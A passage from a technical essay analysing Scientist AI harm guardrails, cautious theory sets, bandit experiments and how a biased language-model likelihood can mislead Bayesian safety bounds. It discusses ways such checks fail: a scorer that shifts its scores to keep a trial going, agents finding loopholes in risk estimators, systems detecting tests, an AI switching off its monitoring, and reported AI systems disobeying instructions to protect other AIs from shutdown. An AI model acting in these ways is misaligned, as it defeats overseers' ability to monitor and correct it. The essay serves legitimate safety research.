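|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 10% | None |
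| 0.05 | 10%, 50% | 50% | At least 50% |
| 0.004 | 10%, 50%, 80% | 80% | At least 96% |

Only the lowest cut-off stops the trial at the 60% limit. The last column is 1 − α ÷ 0.1, where 0.1 is the prior of the true theory.

### What the guarantee requires

The bound on harm relies on the true theory being among those considered and having a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and two false theories, for example one that gives heads a probability of 60% and one that gives it 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Getting 55 heads and 45 tails in 100 flips is quite ordinary, and it moves even odds to about 58 to 1 in favour of the first theory. Later flips can reverse this, and in the long run the probability of each theory comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. When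 all the theories are false, the real probability of harm may be higher than the highest one they give.

The likelihoods and the probability of harm that each theory implies must be exact. The guardrail also has to compute the posterior and find the most alarming theory in the set. A forum commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, describes the requirement that a countable set contain the true theory as the frontier of this research, not an embarrassment. For Scientist AI, exact likelihoods seem at least as hard to obtain as such a set.

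Finally, α must be low enough relative to the true theory's prior, and nobody knows that prior. The Scientist AI's prior halves with every extra bit of description, so a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee for that theory would need α below 4 × 10⁻³².

That cut-off would admit a huge number of strange theories. One might copy the true theory but add that pressing a certain untried button kills someone. If the exception takes 20 bits to write, the strange theory's prior is about a millionth of the true theory's. Both theories fit everything observed so far equally well, so the data never change that ratio. The strange theory therefore stays in the cautious set, and the button stays blocked, until someone presses it despite the block.

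### Pessimists and imitators

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, based a safety guarantee on such strange theories. Their agent seeks reward, but it considers only its most probable models of the world, taking enough of them to cover a fraction β of the posterior, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. For any event that has never happened, one possible model matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. If the agent's set includes that model, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

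Until the event happens, this model's posterior remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. Cohen and Hutter use the inverse posterior to prove that, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × prior of the true model), the agent never causes the event for the first time. If that prior is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.99995%. The agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but the proof does not establish how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computable in practice only for very simple model classes.

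The cautious set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), in which an imitator learns to act like a person, the demonstrator. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

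Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly do not match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the demonstrator and a cut-off α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. The proven limit on requests for help is far weaker. It grows with 1 ÷ α³, which is 10⁴² here, so it is too large to be informative for runs of this length. They call this dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

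They also suggest handling a tiny prior by letting the demonstrator act alone for a while, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true theory has done well by then, α can be much higher. In a harm guardrail, the higher α would remove the strange button theory from the cautious set. That helps if the button is harmless, but if the button does kill, the theory removed is the true one and the guarantee no longer protects anyone from the button.

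### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculations. In each episode, an agent repeatedly chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine, known as a "bandit". Each arm has ten visible features, which are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features that equal 1. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with the same prior probability.

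The machine explodes and ends the episode if the reward from one pull exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit at the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so a typical best arm has about an even chance of exploding on each pull. They intended this conflict between reward and safety to resemble the one between profits and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm.

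They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each rejects an arm if its estimate of the chance of an explosion exceeds a limit C.

| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory's | Almost no deaths at low C, but many at 10% |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No deaths at low C but frequent deaths at higher C, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
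| Independent-data rule | That of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, like the cautious set with a low α |
| Cautious set | The highest in the set | Depends strongly on α |

Even the cheating guardrail cannot protect the agent if C is too high. If each pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%.

With α close to 1, the cautious-set guardrail rarely rejected an arm. The agent got more reward but died often, and at C = 10% the deaths came early enough to reduce its reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with both more deaths and less reward. Lowering α can therefore make the agent safer while reducing its reward, but the experiment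 gives little reason to prefer an intermediate α to the posterior average.

The independent-data rule was cautious here even though its assumptions were false. The agent's choices depended on earlier rewards, and some hidden lists made identical predictions.

In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes with no guardrail and no deaths. Each theory has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off α below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, there is no guarantee. At higher cut-offs, the cautious set still overestimated the risk far more often than guaranteed.

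For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, however, a high α usually led to an underestimate of the risk. The good overall record came from safer arms. A likely reason is that very dangerous arms are unusual, and a wrong theory will tend to assign them a more typical risk. Developers who checked only how often the bound held across all actions could easily miss these underestimates.

### When a network has to estimate the bound

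The bandit has few enough theories for a computer to check them all. In a larger system, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior, the harm probabilities or the bound itself. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of the network's errors as the last of six open problems. They ask how to correct conservatively for potentially dangerous errors, and how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A related worry in the seminar announcement is that the optimisation used to train the estimator might itself create loopholes where it tends to underestimate harm.

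The paper only raises questions about errors in the learned estimator, but it suggests a direction for each of the other five problems. A mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might limit excessive caution. Neural networks that learn to sample theories could approximate the posterior. A search that favours plausible and alarming theories could look for the cautious one. Partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, might replace theories too large to work with. A system could also learn to interpret a definition of harm written in ordinary language, and keep several interpretations where the wording is ambiguous.

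Missing a theory is an especially awkward error for this approach because it can only lower the highest probability of harm that the search finds or leave it unchanged. Suppose the most alarming theory in the cautious set has a posterior of 0.5%. A network that draws 100 theories in exact proportion to the posterior will miss it 61% of the time. With 1,000 draws, the chance of missing it falls to 0.7%, but the network would still almost certainly miss a theory with a posterior of one in a billion. Missing such an improbable theory barely changes an average across theories, but it can remove the entire warning that the maximum would have given. Bengio and colleagues accept that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

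Even the posterior is difficult to check. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists two relevant open problems: choosing a prior for a Bayesian Scientist AI, and efficiently measuring how closely a generative flow network's samples match their target.

Later work has not settled the choice between an average and a maximum. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study a common safeguard that penalises a reward-seeking agent for departing from a trusted policy, and report a problem when that policy is a Bayesian predictor. The result concerns imitation, but it is another reason to doubt that a good Bayesian forecast is enough to restrain an agent.

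In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use the predictor's own estimate of harm, which approximates a posterior average, instead of the cautious set. Their guardrail still reacts more strongly to minority theories than one with a fixed limit, because it measures how much releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer, and a theory with a posterior of 2% predicts that releasing it would raise the risk to 80%. If the other theories predict no effect, the average rises only to 1.7%, but the log-odds rise by 2.8, enough for a reasonably strict guardrail to block the answer. If the risk is already 20% without the answer, however, the same 80% prediction raises the log-odds by only 0.07.

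The 2026 paper says designers should set the guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. It leaves for future work a separate estimator of the error in the predicted risk, which would let the threshold adapt around safety-critical decisions. That estimator could also be wrong, and its mistakes would matter most if it underestimated the error for a dangerous action.

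## The case that a language-model likelihood breaks the argument

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio says we cannot accept confidently wrong predictions about harm from a superintelligent AI. A language model that supplies the likelihoods could cause such predictions by making the predictor converge on a wrong posterior, bringing in goals from its own training, or misinterpreting theories that people state in words.

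Most of the published criticism consists of forum posts about the 2024 and 2025 papers or comments on Bengio's 2026 interview, and none of it specifically addresses a language-model likelihood. Much of the case against such a likelihood comes from applying LawZero's own requirements to it.

### More computation, same wrong target

If a fixed language model scores the theories, more computation only brings the predictor closer to the posterior based on that learned likelihood, so LawZero's promise that more computation also makes the system safer no longer holds.

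Developers could use the extra computation to average repeated likelihood scores, but this would reduce only the random part of the error. Suppose a language model's score for a theory is one nat too low on average and varies by about one nat from call to call. Averaging 100 independent calls reduces the variation to about 0.1 nats but leaves the one-nat bias. The more stable scores could then look more trustworthy than they are.

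*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also objects that the safety argument is circular. The 2024 harm bound holds only if a correct theory is among those the system considers. Confirming this in an open-ended domain means confirming that the system's model of the world is adequate, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. A learned likelihood has the same problem, since anyone who could check it against exact likelihoods everywhere would not need it. However, where researchers can turn a theory into a program, they can calculate the likelihood and compare it with the language model's score. They must still assume that the language model makes similar errors on theories nobody can run, but that assumption is not circular.

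Causal theories are a harder case. In *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a critic argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of people use a skin cream and have a rash, 20% only use the cream, 10% only have a rash, and 50% have neither. The cream might cause rashes, in which case 40% of people use it and half of them get a rash. Or rashes might lead people to use the cream, in which case 30% have a rash and two-thirds of them use it. Both theories predict that 20% of people have a rash and use the cream, and both can match the other three figures, so their exact likelihoods are equal.

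A language model that has read many complaints about creams might still score the first theory higher. The whole difference in scores is error, because background knowledge belongs in the prior. A scorer that adds it to the likelihood counts it again with every new set of data.

A commenter on the post replies that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. The critic answers that this would produce an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. A better reply available to LawZero is that the training data include the results of human experiments. If researchers hand out the cream at random and rashes follow, the two theories no longer fit the data equally well. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared the system to a theoretical scientist who studies experimental data but plans no experiments.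 The objection is therefore strongest on questions nobody has tested, where a language model's habits could decide between theories that fit the data equally well.

### The reply that no language model is needed

Bengio and colleagues' most direct answer (2026) is that their Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model. They connect this decision to meaning, because their guarantees need the Predictor to learn what statements mean from a large dataset of labelled facts and claims. If the data do not sufficiently determine what a statement means, the Predictor should be uncertain or give no answer.

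Their design also uses the Predictor itself, rather than a separate scorer, to estimate the probability of data given a theory. Training penalises contradictions among the Predictor's answers, including these estimates. This is an advantage over a frozen language model.

But answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In the drug trial, the mistaken likelihood of 0.235 and the resulting posterior of 29.2% satisfy Bayes' rule. Only something outside this set of answers, such as a measurement, a proof or the output of a program, can show that the likelihood should be 0.64. The theory that 80% of patients get a rash implies 0.64 by simple arithmetic, which the Predictor can learn, but the theory that "the drug irritates skin that is already inflamed" doesn't imply any number.

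The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues state what data labelling must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they list properties the training objective must have without presenting an objective that has them all. They establish in their reply that the ideal design does not include a flawed likelihood, but whether anyone can build a system without one is still open.

They do see a use for experiments that start from a language model. Fine-tuning one (training it further) with the Scientist AI objective and labelled data could provide evidence that the approach is safer and reasons more accurately than the usual one. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) describes this as one of two tracks at LawZero. The other trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same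 data. According to the summary, fine-tuning gives up the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves without capabilities collapsing.

Such a result would support the training method, but researchers would learn less from it about the likelihood, because a model can stop giving strategic answers and still weigh evidence badly. To detect that, they would have to compare the model's likelihoods with known ones.

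### Goals that come with the language model

Much of the argument that a language model can bring goals with it comes from Bengio himself. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a result of reward, since it is unclear how a system benefits from protecting another. But people do protect others like themselves, so he concludes that imitation of human text is still a major source of hidden goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies the same worry to his proposal, arguing that the system would be hard to train without human data and that training on human data brings back an AI that can play a malicious character.

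How much this matters depends on where developers use the language model. If training starts from it, it affects one of the theorem's two factors, the share of dangerous predictors before training. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues compare this share with the share in a neutral reference, roughly an even spread over all predictors with similar losses. The actual share can be up to e^K times the neutral one, where K is the "initialization distortion".

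Suppose one predictor in a billion is dangerous under the neutral reference. If K is 10, the starting share of dangerous predictors can be as high as 1 in 45,000. If K is 21, the limit exceeds 100% and the theorem no longer provides any protection. The appendix explains why a fresh network might do better than the neutral reference. Developers can set it up so that its first answers are all close to 50%, and an estimated chance of harm that high would not allow a dangerous action. A pre-trained language model no longer has this advantage because it already gives confident answers.

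If the language model is the scorer, its biases become part of the target, and a better starting network does not help. A model that imitates people estimates the probability that a person would write the data after reading the theory. If people seldom write about some hazard, the theory that describes it may get a low score even for data it explains well. Training for human approval could add a different bias. "The clinic gave the wrong dose" and "the patient has a rare allergy" might explain a rash equally well, but if raters tended to prefer explanations that blame nobody, the model could learn to score the allergy higher.

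### Bias or pursuit of an outcome

Training such a scorer on human approval does not by itself show a breach of consequence-invariant training, which forbids selecting predictors for what happens once their answers are in use. The raters judged earlier answers from a different system. If the scorer later marks a theory too low, the predictor learns to copy that mistake, but nobody has ranked predictors by their effects on the world.

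The argument breaks if the language model's scores depend on what will happen once the predictor adopts them. Training on such scores selects the predictor for its consequences, even though the selection happens indirectly, through the language model.

In the drug example, the guardrail stops the trial when the forecast for the next patient exceeds a limit. One scorer always rates the 80% theory one nat too low, while another lowers the theory's score by whatever amount is needed to keep the trial going.

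| Scorer | Limit of 60% | Limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Error of 1 nat, forecast of 55.3%, trial continues | Error of 1 nat, forecast of 55.3%, trial stops |
| Pursues continuation | Error of just over 0.4 nats, trial continues | Error of just over 1.9 nats, trial continues |

With a limit of 60%, the biased scorer damages the forecast more than the scorer with a goal does. Only the scorer with a goal has an error that changes to fit the obstacle.

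This matches the definition of agency in Bengio's 2025 talk, where an AI is agentic if it brings about outcomes robustly, despite randomness and even opponents. He suggests measuring this by how unlikely the outcome would be by chance. If only one move in 100 is good in Go and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 664 bits of agency. A constant error of one nat needs no such precision, and it no longer keeps the trial going once someone lowers the limit.

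Developers can test whether the score depends on its consequences by keeping the theory and the data the same and changing only what the prompt says about how people will use the score. If the score changes, it depends on consequences. As a simple precaution, developers can also leave that information out of every prompt. Neither measure is enough, because a language model may infer from a theory about toxins that the score will be used in a safety decision. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

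The formal definition of consequence-invariance does not help here. Reshuffling possible futures never changes a score, so the learned-likelihood posterior passes the test with either scorer. Because the test ignores the reasons for a score, it does not count an innocent mistake as a preference, but it also does not detect a purposeful one.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards a predictor for bringing about preferred futures must fail their formal test. But their argument concerns a reward for one of two futures that are equally probable under the prior. It does not apply to a scorer that works by discrediting theories, because that scorer never has to favor one such future over the other.

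Inherited bias alone is a weaker objection than the critics suggest, because it makes the answers worse without giving the system a goal. The stronger objection is that developers cannot show they have respected the ban unless they know why a language model gives the scores it does, and at present they can only gather evidence about this from its behaviour.

### Objections that an exact likelihood would not answer

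Some of the forum criticism would still apply even if every likelihood were perfect. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that people can give the predictor goals by adding software around it, and that no theorem about training can stop them. It calls this a governance problem rather than a mathematical one.

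In the comments under the 80000_Hours post, Linch doubts that an AI that only answers questions can compete with one that acts. Linch argues that in a war, a machine that advises soldiers where to aim is at a disadvantage against one that shoots. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, expects many people to ask a Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without first asking whether that is safe. Bengio addresses the doubt about competitiveness in the same interview, where he says the predictor can become the basis of an agent. Developers would ask it how probable it is that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and he believes the agent could keep the same guarantees. The 2026 theorem does not cover such agents or misuse.

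Linch also describes a hopeful scenario in which people ask a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether a plan for aligning AI would end in disaster, and it answers "88.5%". The likelihood matters here because no program can calculate how probable today's evidence is under each theory of how a future AI will behave. A scorer's biases could therefore shift that number a long way without anyone noticing.

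### When "harm occurs" becomes "harm is reported"

A guardrail also needs the word "harm" to mean the right thing, and the word may have the wrong meaning even when the likelihoods are exact. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an example in which two theories agree about everything except a variable that marks harm. In one theory the variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other it is 1 when somebody has recorded that harm occurred. As long as the recording works, the theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability.

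Suppose the real-harm theory starts at 40% and the recorded-harm theory at 60%. Years of correct records leave these probabilities unchanged. Then a software fault stores "no harm" for a patient with an obvious rash. If that entry had a probability of 1% under the real-harm theory and 99% under the recorded-harm theory, the real-harm theory falls from 40% to 0.7%. It falls because it implied that the record would match the patient's actual condition. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we should not expect the real-harm theory to win out naturally, even if nobody ever makes a mistake in recording harm. An agent able to interfere with the records could also cause harm that the data never show.

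The proposed remedy is the cautious set, which, with a low enough cut-off, very probably contains both theories until the recording first fails. If the real-harm theory treats tampering with the records as harmful in itself, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a failure, the data no longer follow the real-harm theory, so the guarantee stops applying.

A language model can confuse an event with a record of that event even when the records are not at fault. Under one theory, half of all patients get a rash but nurses record only 40% of the rashes. Under a milder theory, a fifth of patients get a rash and nurses record every one. Both theories imply that 20% of records mention a rash, so if 2 records out of 10 do, each has a likelihood of 0.0067. But a model that treats a rash and a recorded rash as the same thing will score the first theory as if it implied a rash in half of the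 records, which gives a likelihood of only 0.00098. This misreading alone favours the milder theory by a factor of 6.9, or 1.9 nats. Wherever people under-report a harm, the same mistake favours theories that understate it.

The general problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. Developers normally teach a model what a variable means by giving it examples with known values, but they have no such examples for hidden facts. When the model answers a question about harm, they cannot easily tell whether the answer reflects the model's inference about the patient or its prediction of what a person would say.

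### What holds a meaning in place

LawZero's first defence is to treat the truth of a claim as a separate hidden variable. When a record shows that a nurse wrote "no reaction", the Explainer has to include "the patient had no reaction" among the possible explanations, alongside others such as a busy ward. The Predictor must then give the fact a probability separate from that of the statement. Bengio and colleagues note that this provides training on factual questions even in fields where the data contain only people's claims. However, having a separate variable for the fact does not guarantee that the Predictor gives it the right meaning.

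For that, they rely on what they call semantic anchoring. A statement about the world has to fit many kinds of evidence at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and reports from different people and periods. "The rash went unreported" makes no sense if "rash" means "reported rash". A hidden second meaning would need extra description to fit all such sentences, so the preference for short theories counts against it.

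This is a good argument for common words. It is consistent with the 2024 example, where the right theory has no natural advantage, because the evidence differs. Everything the system learns about harm in that example comes through one recording process, whereas in the 2026 design a blood test or a photograph can contradict the patient's chart. Anchoring works to the extent that some evidence bypasses the recording process. It is weakest for harms that nobody has yet observed, and for harms that disable the means of observing them, such as an AI system switching off its own monitoring.

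The remaining ambiguity is supposed to make the guardrail more careful. The paper requires the Predictor to give the intended meaning some probability unless the data logically rule it out. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of causing real harm but only a 1% chance of causing recorded harm, and the risk without the action is 1% on both readings. If the Predictor gives each reading 50%, its estimate is 40.5%, and the log-odds of harm rise by 4.2. If it gives the recorded-harm reading 99%, the estimate is 1.8% and the log-odds rise by only 0.6, which a lenient guardrail would allow. The defence therefore depends on the Predictor accurately estimating how ambiguous a word is. Bengio and colleagues cite the language skills of existing models as a reason to expect that the Predictor will learn adequate meanings, but they add that such skills alone do not guarantee that a factual statement refers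 to the right thing.

They also concede that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The network might represent things that it cannot put into words, so these would never appear in an explanation. They argue that the theorem does not need a full solution, because a dangerous hidden process would have to appear either in the explanations or as a coherent pattern of departures from the posterior, and such patterns should be rare. This argument can fail with a language-model likelihood. If the misreading is already in the learned-likelihood posterior, a predictor that reproduces it perfectly does not depart from that posterior at all.

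Bengio was asked at his 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he named the possibility that a hidden variable's meaning drifts. He has arguments against this happening but cannot completely rule it out. He suggested evaluations that compare how the system uses a statement with what a normal language model would say. These would catch a drifted meaning that only the new system has, but not one it shares with the language model.

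The tests proposed in the 2026 paper look more useful for this purpose. They compare pairs of statements that differ in one respect, such as "the drug harmed the patient" and "the doctor wrote that the drug harmed the patient", and check whether answers are consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Researchers could test a scorer in the same way by changing only one number in the theory about nurses, the share of rashes that they record, from 40% to 100%. The log-likelihood of 2 rashes in 10 records should then fall by 1.9 nats. If the scorer's answer barely changes, it is failing to distinguish a rash from a report of one.

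## Whether more data corrects a biased likelihood

In the example of the under-reported rashes, a misreading favoured the milder theory by 1.9 nats after ten records. More records would make this error larger, although they do fix a bad prior. A theory that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 is 6.9 nats behind, but that penalty applies only once, whereas a scorer that misreads a theory repeats the mistake for every record. After 100 records with the same share of rashes, the misreading favours the milder theory by about 19 nats, a factor of well over 100 million.

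### How errors add up

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so their logarithms add. For two theories A and B and independent observations x₁ to xₙ,

ln(posterior odds of A over B) = ln(prior odds) + sum over all i of [ln P(xᵢ | A) − ln P(xᵢ | B)]

Suppose a language model's log score for each observation x is off by e_A(x) under theory A and e_B(x) under theory B. The log-odds of A over B are then off by the sum of e_A(xᵢ) − e_B(xᵢ) over all observations. Any error that is the same under both theories cancels.

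If no error exceeds ε nats in either direction, each difference lies between −2ε and 2ε. After n observations, the errors can therefore multiply or divide the odds by at most exp(2nε). With ε at 0.01, every probability is within about 1% of its correct value, yet 500 observations could shift the odds by a factor of about 22,000. This worst case requires every error to favour the same theory.

Independent errors that average zero mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of observations. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the log-odds are typically off by 3.2 nats after 500 observations and by 32 after 50,000. A systematic error of 0.01 nats per score that always favours the same theory adds up to 10 nats after 500 observations and 1,000 after 50,000.

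However, the noise cancels out only if it averages zero on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the scores for theory A vary randomly by about 20% around the correct probability. The average of their logarithms is then about 0.02 nats too low, because a logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. If the scores for theory B are steady, each observation puts A about 0.02 nats further behind on average. A language model set to give the same answer to the same prompt also repeats the same error whenever an observation recurs, so those errors don't average out.

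Whether the true theory survives depends on how fast it gains evidence. Its average gain per observation over a rival is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another name for the relative entropy in the 2024 harm bound:

D = average of [ln P(x | true theory) − ln P(x | rival)], for data from the true theory

D is never negative, and it is zero only if the two theories make identical predictions. Let d be the average of e_rival(x) − e_true(x), the differential error in the rival's favour. With learned scores, the true theory gains D − d per observation. It eventually wins from any prior above zero if D is larger than d, and eventually loses if d is larger.

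### A guardrail that more tests make worse

Suppose a company wants to release a new pesticide, and a laboratory tests it repeatedly on cell cultures. According to the true theory, 60% of tests come out positive, and releasing the pesticide has a 30% chance of harming people. According to a rival theory, 50% of tests come out positive, and the chance of harm is 1%. Each theory has a prior probability of 50%, and a guardrail blocks the release if the estimated chance of harm is above 5%.

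With exact scores, each positive test moves the log-odds towards the true theory by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = 0.182 nats, and each negative test moves them back by 0.223 nats. Since 60% of tests are positive, the true theory gains 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201 nats per test on average. After 500 tests it is about 10 nats ahead, the estimated chance of harm is 30%, and the guardrail blocks the release.

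But suppose the true theory is a sentence such as "the pesticide damages most cell cultures", and the language model assigns a 72% probability to a positive test if that theory is true. A positive test now counts 0.365 nats in the theory's favour and a negative one 0.580 nats against it. On average, the theory loses 0.0131 nats per test (0.6 × 0.365 − 0.4 × 0.580), because 40% of tests are negative and the model assigns that result a probability of only 28%. In the condition above, D is 0.0201 and d is 0.0333.

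The first four columns of the table assume that exactly 60% of tests are positive. The last column allows for chance.

| Tests | Estimated harm, exact scores | Posterior of the true theory, misread | Estimated harm, misread | Chance that the guardrail blocks, misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5% | 50% | 15.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 26.6% | 21% | 7.1% | 54% |
| 500 | 30.0% | 0.14% | 1.0% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 30.0% | 4 in a trillion | 1.0% | 12% |
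| 5,000 | 30.0% | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.0% | 3% |

The guardrail is right before anyone has run a test, and the evidence makes it wrong.

Luck can still decide the outcome after hundreds of tests. Bengio and colleagues give formulas in their 2024 paper for both the average gain per observation and its spread. With the misread theory, the log-odds after 500 tests have a standard deviation of about 10 nats, more than the average loss of 6.6. The guardrail would still block the release if a run had 306 or more positives instead of 300. After 5,000 tests, luck is rarely enough for the guardrail to block it.

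More data would correct a smaller error. If the model assigned the true theory a 65% rate of positive tests, that theory would still gain 0.0147 nats per test on its rival, and the estimated harm would approach 30% as data accumulated. Any assigned rate between 50% and just over 69% leads to the same result. More data amplifies larger errors, and the threshold depends on the rival theory. If the rival implied 59% positive tests instead of 50%, D would be only 0.0002 nats, and an assigned rate slightly above 61% would be enough for the rival to win. Small errors therefore matter most when theories agree closely about ordinary data but disagree about harm.

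### The theory closest to the data as scored

Statisticians have studied this problem as misspecification, which usually means that the true process is missing from the list of theories. Here the true theory is on the list, but the scorer replaces it with a different one, so Bayes' rule compares a theory that predicts 72% with one that predicts 50%, when the true figure is 60%.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior still settles within a limited set of theories, the "asymptotic carrier". Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) explain in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that these are the theories with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real process, because they give the data the highest likelihood in the long run. In the pesticide example, the divergence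 is 0.0333 nats for the misread true theory and 0.0201 for the rival, so the posterior settles on the rival.

Kleijn and van der Vaart assume independent observations. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) extends the result to data with complicated dependencies, which is closer to what an AI system would learn from. Under Shalizi's conditions, a theory's posterior density changes exponentially at a rate equal to the smallest divergence on the list minus the theory's own. For the misread theory, this rate is 0.0201 − 0.0333, or about −0.0131 nats per test, as before.

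The 2026 safety argument requires informative data as well as a correct theory on the list. Bengio and colleagues call data informative if, as the dataset grows, what it reveals about the true causal model approaches everything that observable facts could reveal. The pesticide tests meet this requirement, since enough of them can distinguish the 60% theory from its rival. But the requirement doesn't cover the scorer, so a misreading can still make the true theory lose. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and they say that the Predictor approaches its target with more computation, "not more data". In the pesticide example, more data moves that target further from the truth.

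Bengio and colleagues come closer to this case in their 2024 paper. They note that their result for independent data can be adapted when the true theory is missing, by replacing it with the theories closest to it in relative entropy. The posterior then concentrates on those theories. A bound on harm derived this way protects against the harm those theories predict, which is 1% in the pesticide example.

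The posterior also does not always settle on one closest theory. Berk gives an example in which it never settles on any distribution over the asymptotic carrier. Something similar happens in the pesticide example if the model reads the true theory as predicting about 69.5%, which makes both theories equally wrong. The log-odds then swing back and forth ever more widely, as they do with the fair coin and its two false theories. After 500 tests, there is a 61% chance that the posterior gives one of the theories more than 99%, and after 50,000 tests the chance is 96%. The favoured theory is the rival about half of the time. A confident posterior is therefore weak evidence that the data have settled the question.

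When the list of theories is long, Kleijn and van der Vaart's result also requires that the prior put enough weight near the closest theory and that the list not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure even in fitting linear models. Their models assumed that the noise in the data was equally large everywhere, when it actually varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly bad models with more terms, because a blend of bad models can predict better than the best single one, and Bayes' rule favors the blend.

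Even when the posterior centres on the closest theory, its stated uncertainty may be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, consider a model that assumes measurements with a variance of one. If the real variance is larger, the posterior's ranges are too narrow, and their chance of containing the right value can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the real standard deviation is three times the assumed one, a nominal 95% range contains the right value only 49% of the time. A scorer could cause the same problem by treating nine news reports copied from one source as nine independent observations.

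### Good forecasts with the wrong harm

A larger list of theories might help, because some theory on it may fit the data even after a misreading. Shalizi's main example, a process that produces even-length runs of ones separated by zeros, partly supports this. None of the listed theories can describe the process exactly, but some come arbitrarily close.

A guardrail, however, needs more than a close fit to the observations. Suppose the pesticide example includes a third theory, "the pesticide slightly irritates cells", which really implies 52% positive tests and a 3% chance of harm, but the language model wrongly assigns it a 60% rate of positive tests. That rate matches the real process exactly, so the posterior concentrates on this theory. The system then forecasts further tests accurately but estimates the chance of harm at 3%, and the guardrail allows a release whose real risk is 30%.

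With only the original two theories, an outside check could at least show that something was wrong. The winning theory predicts 250 positives in 500 tests and gives a result of 300 or more a chance of roughly 1 in 200,000. Bayes' rule does not take this poor fit into account, because it compares theories only with one another. Once the third theory is on the list, the same check finds no problem, since the mistake is in the link between the words and the test results. Exposing that mistake would require evidence about harm itself.

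### A likelihood that keeps learning

So far the scorer has stayed fixed while the data grew. But Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to estimate likelihoods itself, and new data could improve those estimates if it showed what sentences like "the pesticide damages most cell cultures" imply. Many laboratory reports that give both a description and a measured rate could show this. Another thousand tests of the same pesticide would teach the system much less about what such sentences imply.

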